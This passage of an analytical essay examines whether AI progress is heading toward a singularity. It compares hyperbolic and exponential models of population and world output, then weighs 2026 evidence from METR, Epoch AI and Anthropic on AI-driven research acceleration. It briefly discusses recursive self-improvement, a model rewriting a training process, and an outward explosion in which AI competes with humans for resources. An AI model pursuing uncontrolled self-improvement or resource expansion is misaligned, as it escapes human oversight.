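| 1700 to 2000 | close to hyperbolic | year 2030 |
| since 2000 | slower than the hyperbola | none |

For the long middle period, Yakovenko uses dN/dt = N/T + N²/C, where N is population and T and C are constants. While N is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As N grows, the second term dominates and the curve bends towards an asymptote. Around 1693, the speed of growth at a given population roughly quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. This fits his explanation, but two quantities that both grew with industry would rise together regardless of which drove the other.

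The change of regime moved the asymptote 1,100 years earlier. Using Yakovenko's data and equation, a statistician in 1690 would have predicted an infinite population in 3130, while one in 1990 would have predicted it in about 2030. Von Foerster and colleagues thought the date had been much more stable, claiming that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In Birchenall's counterexample, an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, would have expected today's population by the year 1000. The date's apparent stability depends on the curve and estimates used, so it is poor evidence that a single law applied throughout.

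On Yakovenko's account, population rose by one order of magnitude, from 0.58 billion to about 6 billion, while the fast hyperbola held. Ord's point that a hyperbola might hold over many orders of magnitude could still be true of AI, but human population is not an example of this.

The hyperbola also gives no guidance on what comes after it. To replace the infinity with something finite, Yakovenko adds a constant to the formula:

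N = 2.63 × 10^11 / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

Long before 2030, the 32 years make hardly any difference and the curve is nearly the same as the hyperbola. Near 2030 they keep the denominator away from zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion and then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The formula fits the data up to 2023 well. But it is symmetrical, so the fall after 2030 mirrors the rise before it, and no observation supports the fall. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed a different correction in 1996, in which the yearly increase peaks and the population levels off. Yakovenko rejects it because the yearly increase peaked decades before the date of the hyperbola's asymptote. The United Nations, which works from birth and death rates instead of a single curve, projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It put the 2024 population at 8.2 billion, already close to Yakovenko's maximum,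 although he fitted his curve to slightly lower World Bank figures.

These forecasts differ by billions of people within a lifetime, though they all start from nearly the same population history. Knowing that a hyperbola must fail by 2030 was not enough to choose between them.

### World output, as one hyperbola or several exponentials

Economists have found a similar pattern in production. Michael Kremer reported in 1993 that the growth rates of population and of the economy had risen substantially over the past million years, and that growth had been roughly proportional to the number of people then alive. He explained this with equations in which both population and productivity grow hyperbolically. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a curve of this type, allowing for random shocks, to estimates of world output over about twelve thousand years. The fitted curve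 also reaches infinity within this century.

Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of exponentials, each with a constant doubling time. In the version that Hutter quotes, the economy doubled every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years after farming spread, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The doubling time thus fell by a factor of 278 and then by a factor of 60. A further drop by a factor in that range would bring it to between three weeks and three months. Hanson suggests that superhuman AI might cause such a drop, and that the economy could then double every month or even every week.

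The two readings lead to different expectations for AI. On a hyperbola, growth speeds up continuously and reaches an asymptote at a particular date. In a series of exponentials, growth speeds up only when something new arrives, which can't be predicted from the trend, and no era ends in an asymptote. Recent growth looks more like Hanson's picture, since, as Christiano notes, world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950. But a defender of the hyperbola can answer that the acceleration depended on population and ended when population growth slowed.

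The older figures can't settle the dispute. Nobody measured world output in the year 1000, so historians reconstruct it largely by multiplying a rough population by a rough income per person, which they take to have been near subsistence for most of history. A hyperbola in ancient output therefore comes partly from the hyperbola in ancient population. Yakovenko's population figures combine one reconstruction for the years before 1800, another for 1800 to 1949, and modern records after that. With only a handful of uncertain points for thousands of years, a smooth curve and a curve with two corners can fit about equally well.

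If the mechanism in Kremer's equations is right, AI could restart the old loop, though it would not remove the other limits. The loop depended on births, and it weakened when richer families stopped having more children. A company that can turn money into AI researchers doesn't need to wait for parents to want larger families or for a generation to grow up.

### What could end the climb

The most distant limits come from physics. Hutter notes that some physical theories, taken in isolation, allow infinite computation in finite time, but that modern physics as a whole imposes severe limits. He uses the word "computronium" for the best computer that a given amount of matter can form. Today's computers are so far from that limit that he thinks turning the planet into computronium would reasonably approximate a true singularity, although every quantity would stay finite.

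Using more matter can sustain growth only for a while. As Ord points out, the solar system has just one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Expansion beyond it would be slow, and because nothing travels faster than light, the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time. Exponential growth eventually outpaces cubic growth, so a process that needs resources in proportion to its size can't grow exponentially forever, let alone faster.

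Other limits may be much lower. Ord mentions that even a perfect silicon chip could fall far short of what physics allows, and even an optimal neural network could fall far short of the best use of the same computing power. Further progress would then require a new kind of chip or algorithm. Progress could also stall early because of some weakness in the AI system that started it.

Data are another constraint. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would be enough for tasks without such a check. Training data also contain little of what people know but can't easily put into words. A system might therefore become superhuman at proofs and programs but stay mediocre at work whose quality is hard to score.

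Intelligence itself may have a limit. Noughts and crosses has an optimal strategy, and a player who has learned it can't play any better, however fast it thinks. Hutter uses this game to show that a speed explosion need not bring an intelligence explosion. Perfect play in chess is out of reach in practice, so players can keep getting closer to it. The real world is far richer than either game, and Hutter thinks the scale of intelligence there may be unbounded but finds this hard to establish. Ord adds that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn facts, would lose games in which its opponent has a large enough advantage, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. He warns against assuming that an explosion would stop only at such a limit, because forecasts that treat the resulting AI as all-knowing depend on that assumption.

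People might also choose to stop machine intelligence from rising. Chalmers lists disasters, deliberate prevention and disinclination, meaning a lack of will to go on, among the possible obstacles. Hutter agrees that disinclination is the most likely of these, though not very likely, and says that resisting technology and market forces is politically very difficult. The history of world population is some reason to take human decisions more seriously, since they ended its acceleration well short of any physical limit. But the comparison is limited, because parents who had fewer children usually benefited from their own choice, whereas a company that slows down alone may lose to a competitor.

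How near a ceiling is makes a large difference to what the asymptote's date is worth. Suppose that A starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = 0.1A², which diverges after ten years, and add a brake of the kind Ord suggests, with a ceiling at 1,000:

dA/dt = 0.1A² (1 − A²/1,000²)

At a level of 100, the brake reduces the speed by only 1%. Five weeks before the asymptote, the two curves are at 100 and 99. The braked curve then reaches 99% of its ceiling about six days after the unbraked curve becomes infinite. In this case the asymptote would be an excellent forecast of when the climb ends, but it couldn't be used to predict how high the curve goes. With world population, by contrast, the brake came on decades before the asymptote, and the date turned out to have no significance.

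### From acceleration to plateau

A ceiling limits the level, while other constraints limit how fast the level can rise. A maximum speed, measured in units per year, straightens the curve into a sloping line, and a maximum growth rate makes it settle into an exponential. In Ord's four phases, a minimum cycle time limits the growth rate, turning the acceleration of the second phase into the machine-speed exponential of the third. A ceiling then produces the plateau of the fourth.

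Some of the phases may not be visible. Suppose each round of research doubles the level, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, the curve would have a vertical asymptote at 10 years. With it, the acceleration lasts for 24 rounds and ends after 9.2 years, when the level is about 17 million times its starting value. After that, the level doubles every month.

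What happens next depends on how high the ceiling is. If it is a trillion times the starting level, monthly doubling can continue for roughly 16 months. If it is only a thousand times the starting level, the curve flattens in about year 7, when a round still takes around four months, and the acceleration turns directly into a plateau without the third phase. Ord's full sequence therefore requires the cycle time to reach its minimum before the curve reaches the ceiling.

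World output has already gone through something like the first three phases, with human generations in place of machine cycles. It grew extremely slowly at first, then accelerated for thousands of years, and since 1950 has grown roughly exponentially, much faster than in any earlier century. Population skipped the third phase because its growth rate began to fall as soon as it peaked.

The second phase is the only part of the chart that looks like the approach to an asymptote, and a hyperbola may describe it well. In the example, the level rises more than a thousandfold in the 2.7 years before the monthly rounds begin.

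### The view from inside and outside

Hutter asks what anyone would notice during such a climb. He imagines a society of software minds, perhaps simulated humans at first. He calls its members "insiders" and the biological people who watch it from the ordinary world "outsiders".

What the insiders notice depends on how they use their growing computing power. In the evenly accelerated world mentioned earlier, the only change they see is the outside slowing down. If the speed-up is hyperbolic, the insiders live through an endless future in a finite outside time, and they see the external universe gradually stop. Hutter compares this with a fall into a black hole, where the roles are reversed. The astronaut reaches the centre in a finite time by her own clock, while distant observers see her slow down and never see her cross the edge.

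If the insiders use the extra power to add more members, each individual stays as intelligent as before. The society as a whole might become more capable, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people making a decision and the quality of the result. Individuals have more time to think before each decision only if they get more power relative to their surroundings. Even then the benefit may have a limit, because only so much can be worked out from a fixed amount of information.

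Hutter also argues, though only briefly, that an intelligence explosion is implausible in a society with a fixed amount of computing power, even if its algorithms improve. The software models based on Jones's equation allow an explosion under those conditions, at least in efficiency, provided that new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. His judgement is therefore a prediction about the return to research, which the evidence has not settled.

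For outsiders, the direction of growth matters most. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient at computing. At first, people could record events in the software society and study them in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. Later, their recording equipment would be too slow, and they could measure only coarse properties such as heat. The insiders could still send messages slowly enough for humans to follow, but a human brain can absorb only so much. Well-compressed information also looks like random noise to anyone who can't decode it. Hutter doubts that people at this stage would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

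His account relies on a software society that has little contact with the outside world. But AI systems that design medicines, weapons or chip factories would affect that world long before their thoughts became impossible to follow. People could judge the systems by those effects, just as someone who doesn't understand a chess program can still tell that it wins.

In an outward explosion, the computers stay equally efficient but use more and more matter. People would notice, because they would be competing with more capable rivals for the same materials and energy. Hutter thinks people could escape until the expansion became too fast, with the speed of light as its only theoretical limit. They would not see intelligence become infinite in either case, because they would lose the ability to follow an inward explosion, and the computers would reach them first in an outward one.

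## Whether measured AI progress is bending upward

As with world population, a change in the pace of AI progress should show up in growth rates well before levels. The relevant rates are the doubling time of METR's time horizon and the yearly gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Progress on both measures sped up around 2024, but a single speed-up produces only a steeper exponential, not a vertical asymptote.

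### Time horizons and the starting year

METR revised its time horizons in January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It found that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

All three periods end at the same date, so every figure includes the fast years 2024 and 2025, and a later start just leaves out more of the slow years. This can make it look as if doubling times keep getting shorter. Suppose a horizon doubles every eight months until the end of 2023 and every three months during 2024 and 2025.

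| Start of the period | Length in months | Doublings | Average doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 84 | 15.5 | 5.4 |
| 2023 | 36 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| 2024 | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |

The average falls twice, although the pace changed only once. A fair test would compare separate periods, such as 2024 with 2025 and 2025 with 2026. Even that comparison would be rough, because only a few models set a new record in any one year.

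METR's time horizon can't show whether progress sped up again in 2026. METR regards horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested early in the year, had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Once a model gets that close to the longest tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of successes or failures.

### One change of slope in the ECI

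Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024. In its data up to December 2025, the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates a pace of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. The differences among these three rates could easily be noise. The public record up to September 2026 shows one change of slope, followed by more than two years of steady gains.

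Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which is very fast but still exponential.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared straight lines with a curve that has an asymptote on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, including the hyperbola a + b/(t0 − t), which goes to infinity at the date t0. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This guards against favoring a curve that matches past data closely only because it is flexible.

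On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. But on any single measure, several curves that keep steepening predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The hyperbola is not the best-supported curve, but six-month forecasts are too short to rule it out.

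WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their training on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a bend hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate emphasize programming and mathematics. A new training method that works best on tasks a computer can check would explain the whole pattern without any research feedback. It would also fit a view of growth as a series of S-curves, in which the slope depends on whether another method arrives before gains from the current one level off.

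### Forecasts that contain their own infinity

Some forecasts of the time horizon reach infinity because of the formula they use. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, the doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. Together they take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the forecast reaches infinity at that point. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and counts 2,000 working hours to the year.

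| Doublings | Horizon | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months if every doubling takes four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 months of work | 16 | 20 |
| 10 | 8 years | 26 | 40 |
| 20 | 8,400 years | 35 | 80 |
| 50 | 9 trillion years | 39.8 | 200 |
| no limit | infinite | 40 | never |

In the earlier equation, this corresponds to a returns exponent of about 1.15. The shrinkage is hard to see at first. Three doublings take 10.8 months with it and 12 months without it, and the dates and horizons of real models are too uneven to reveal that five-week difference reliably. But the date of the asymptote depends heavily on the size of the shrinkage. If it were 5% per doubling, all the doublings would be over in 80 months instead of 40.

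The starting level, however, hardly matters. If the horizon began at 16 seconds, the asymptote would still come at 40 months, as long as the first doubling took four. An eight-year horizon would arrive in month 36 instead of month 26. With a constant doubling time, the lower start would delay it by almost four years.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published a model with that scenario, and in one branch of it each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Its main reason was that someone who can carry out a six-month project probably has most of the skills for a twelve-month one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require new skills. Later doublings would then need less extra ability than earlier ones, and a system that could handle a project of any length would have an infinite horizon at a finite level of ability.

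The blogger titotal, who wrote the best-known critique of these models, objected that such a curve produces an early date almost regardless of what present systems can do. The arithmetic above supports this objection. The group's argument about long tasks is reasonable, but it gives only the direction of the change, and the group chose the percentage by judgement. A later version of the model, from December 2025, has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling gets, which at least lets readers see the choice.

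The argument also applies to the unit of measurement, and would hold even if human researchers did all the work. An infinite horizon of this kind would be the artefact Ord describes, in which a system stops failing at one type of task, so it would not be evidence that the research feedback has an asymptote.

### Money, chips and a changing mix of companies

Total AI revenue can accelerate even if no company's growth rate rises, because the faster-growing companies become a larger share of the total. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising.

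Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. On a logarithmic axis, the total bends upward, then approaches a straight line as its growth rate nears the faster company's. Any measure that follows the leading model can bend in the same way when a faster-growing company takes the lead.

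Changes in how companies spend their training budgets can also speed up progress temporarily. Reinforcement learning used very little of the computing power for training early language models, so companies could multiply that amount many times over within a couple of years. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

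A single large training run may explain some of the jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which analysed the jump, found no reliable figures for the computing power behind recent models, but cited leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If so, later models might improve more slowly as computing power returned to its trend. The analysis also warned that Anthropic might optimise more for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would make its own scores higher than Epoch AI's.

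Public scores can't separate these causes from research feedback. That takes records of how the research itself is done, which only the companies have.

### Anthropic's records of automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist on recursive self-improvement, adds that Claude worked together with people or took a more active role on more than 90% of the tasks, and that about 30,000 research and engineering agents were running at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks.

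A share can't exceed 100%, so this series must flatten, but its recent steepness gives very little idea of when. If it gains another 25 points every six months, Claude leads about half of the work in February 2027 and nearly all of it a year later. If instead the odds keep multiplying at the same rate, the share is already about 92% in February 2027. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that has Claude leading the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. All these dates are extrapolated from a rise over only six months. And because the index counts tasks led by Claude, we can't use Amdahl's law to convert it into a speed-up without knowing how much time people spend on the rest.

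Anthropic also tried to estimate the speed-up directly. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had lowered its confidence in this judgement because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. In September it still reported no sustained twofold acceleration. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card published with Claude Opus 5.5 that month.

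Indirect estimates vary widely. Anthropic reported that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line is as good as before, eight times as much code implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. He notes that colleagues at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The result depends mostly on the assumption about quality, since an agent can easily use more lines than a person would for the same task.

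Staff surveys are weaker evidence still. In its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) concluded that the survey cited there offered little evidence on the level of risk because of, among other reasons, its small sample, the wording of its questions and METR's earlier finding that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that the fourfold figure from a later survey, taken literally, would mean AI was worth as much as having every technical employee do everything, meetings included, at four times the speed. Redwood Research thinks this very unlikely.

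### METR's November report

The best evidence for an acceleration caused by AI is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw Anthropic's internal analyses, staff numbers, records of computing power and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

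METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

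The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Scores for these models continue to climb after the jump that came with Mythos, which is hard to reconcile with the view that scores jumped once and otherwise kept their old pace. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at the public models can argue for that view.

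But a jump may still account for part of the rise. If scores normally gain 15 points a year and a larger model adds a one-off 8 points, a line drawn across that year will climb 23 points, making it over 50% steeper even though the underlying pace hasn't changed. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that the data also fit quite well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. This is an informal fit to a few points, but it shows that the estimated slope depends heavily on where one draws the line.

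METR's own checks also gave a wide range of estimates. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of the public acceleration is a company catching up. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow early growth and the AECI's emphasis on tasks with checkable answers among the reasons it might be overestimating. In the other direction, it mentions signs that some growth rates had risen further in the most recent months, and that the AECI had sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects.

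The user dprkay puts the recent AECI trend at 29 points a year. Epoch AI found an earlier break in April 2024, when the slope rose from about 8 points a year to 15, so the slope appears to have roughly doubled twice, with 18 months between the two changes. If it went on doubling every 18 months, the index would grow exponentially. The time horizon, which is roughly an exponential of the index, would then grow as a double exponential, which still has no vertical asymptote. However, the first two slopes describe the public frontier of all companies, while the third comes from one company's internal scores, and the public frontier was still gaining only 14 to 16 points a year in September.

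### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that training compute growth had not sped up enough to explain the change. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounted for 0.8 of the increase. The pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI would have made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast.

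The guess about AI's share is much less certain than the measured rise. Tadepalli, who had earlier estimated the return to research, argued that it leaves out the computing power used for experiments, as distinct from the power used to train finished models. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

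Doubling the pace of progress would take 3.5 times as much labour if AI increased only labour, but twice as much if computing power for research also doubled. A company whose researchers get much faster has a strong reason to buy more chips for them. Counting this extra computing power brings the share of the acceleration due to AI below half in his model. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

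Tadepalli's objection is good, but his result doesn't rule out feedback. The extra chips are partly a response to faster researchers, so AI may have indirectly caused some of that spending. However, feedback through chip purchases is one of the slower, economic loops.

Much of the evidence that could settle the matter is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research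 and that it was hard to measure by how much. METR may still be right, but outsiders can check little more than its benchmark analysis.

METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiments that seemed likely to stop progress within twelve months. It had little confidence in this finding because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned new details. The report also describes AI mainly as an assistant. According to The Indian Express, employees who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they were without AI. That was twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the company's models were improving only twice as fast, then either most of the twelvefold gain did not carry over from individual work to model development, or employees had overestimated much of it.

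On the same day, METR also released its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time.

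### Forecasts after the report

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Shortly before METR published its findings, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not read the redacted evidence. Her reading is reasonable because the measured value is 1.9, with an interval that includes 2, but the case is weaker if Tadepalli is right about the chips.

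Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A simplified calculation shows the effect of compounding. Suppose two years' worth of progress at the old pace was enough to double the pace, and every further two years' worth doubles it again. The next stretch takes one year, the one after it six months, then three months, and all of them are over within two years. This is Yudkowsky's series again, with the pace of research in place of the speed of computers. The data contain at most one doubling of the pace, so all the later doublings are assumptions.

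The AI Futures Project published its own update on 10 November. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, had moved his expected date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, as quoted by thezvi. Such a system can do all the coding and matches the best human's research judgement. All the project's forecasters now thought it likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They calculated that, if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In one of their extrapolations, reported by therandomarchivist, the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 65% if the recent pace continues.

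The group named METR's report as the largest single influence on the change. Its forecast is therefore mostly an interpretation of METR's evidence, and counting the two as separate confirmations would count the same data twice. The surprise is still informative, because Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had given only about a 4% chance to trends accelerating as they did. thezvi, who had already expected rapid progress, still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

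OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol a week after the update. In the system card, as summarised by therandomarchivist, OpenAI rates Astra "High" for self-improvement, the first such rating for a model it has released to customers. In one test, Astra rewrote the training process of a small language model and cut the training time by an average of 42.87%, making training 1.75 times as fast. Sol cut it by an average of 14.59%, making training 1.17 times as fast. The experiments were short, ran on a single type of chip and measured only one round of improvement. They don't show how much a second round would add, or whether the changes would help a large model.

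Measures of research judgement also depend heavily on what one counts. The same post cites results from TasteVal, a benchmark of how well AI systems choose experiments. Performance had recently doubled about every three months when measured by the computing power used for experiments, but took 14.6 months to double when measured by the quality of the final result on a fixed budget. The post also describes RSI Arena, a test from October in which ten AI agents each had to turn a raw language model into a working assistant. All ten succeeded, and the best result, from GPT-6 Astra, closed 76% of the gap to a standard assistant. The task takes skill, but people had already worked out how to do it.

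### Forecast charts and records of real work

Ramez Naam compared these forecasts with records of the tasks that researchers at OpenAI and Google give to AI. OpenAI's first set of records covered January to July 2026. Its models succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and the estimated horizon at 80% success was about 15 minutes. Naam noted in September that July's results were similar to those for the full seven months, so this series showed no acceleration.

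In November OpenAI published a longer series using a revised method, and Google had released similar figures with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam now put the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for vague or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from ECI scores were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high by this standard.

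Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer takes, while a specialist doing familiar work might finish up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges that METR and the *AI 2027* forecasters had both warned of such a difference, but he finds the remaining gap too large to explain this way.

The shape of the curve depends more on how fast the real-work horizon grows than on its level. A hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings, so if the horizon on real tasks doubled every four months, it would reach any given length about 27 months later than forecast, and the curve would keep its shape. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If that continues, the gap will widen and the forecast slopes will prove too steep.

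Four months is a short test because a four-month doubling time predicts only one doubling in that period. As models improve, researchers also probably give them vaguer and harder tasks that would still take a person 15 minutes, so the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. METR's fixed set of tasks avoids this problem but leaves out most of the messiness of ordinary research. Naam's figures are good evidence that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long AI can work alone inside these companies, but weaker evidence that progress there has been slow.

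They also measure something different from METR's November estimate. METR was told that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, whereas OpenAI's horizon counts only the tasks a model finishes without help. A researcher who gives AI dozens of 15-minute jobs and fixes the failures may well work twice as fast. But if a model working alone has to do twenty such jobs in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, and one failure ruins the result, it completes the project about 1% of the time.
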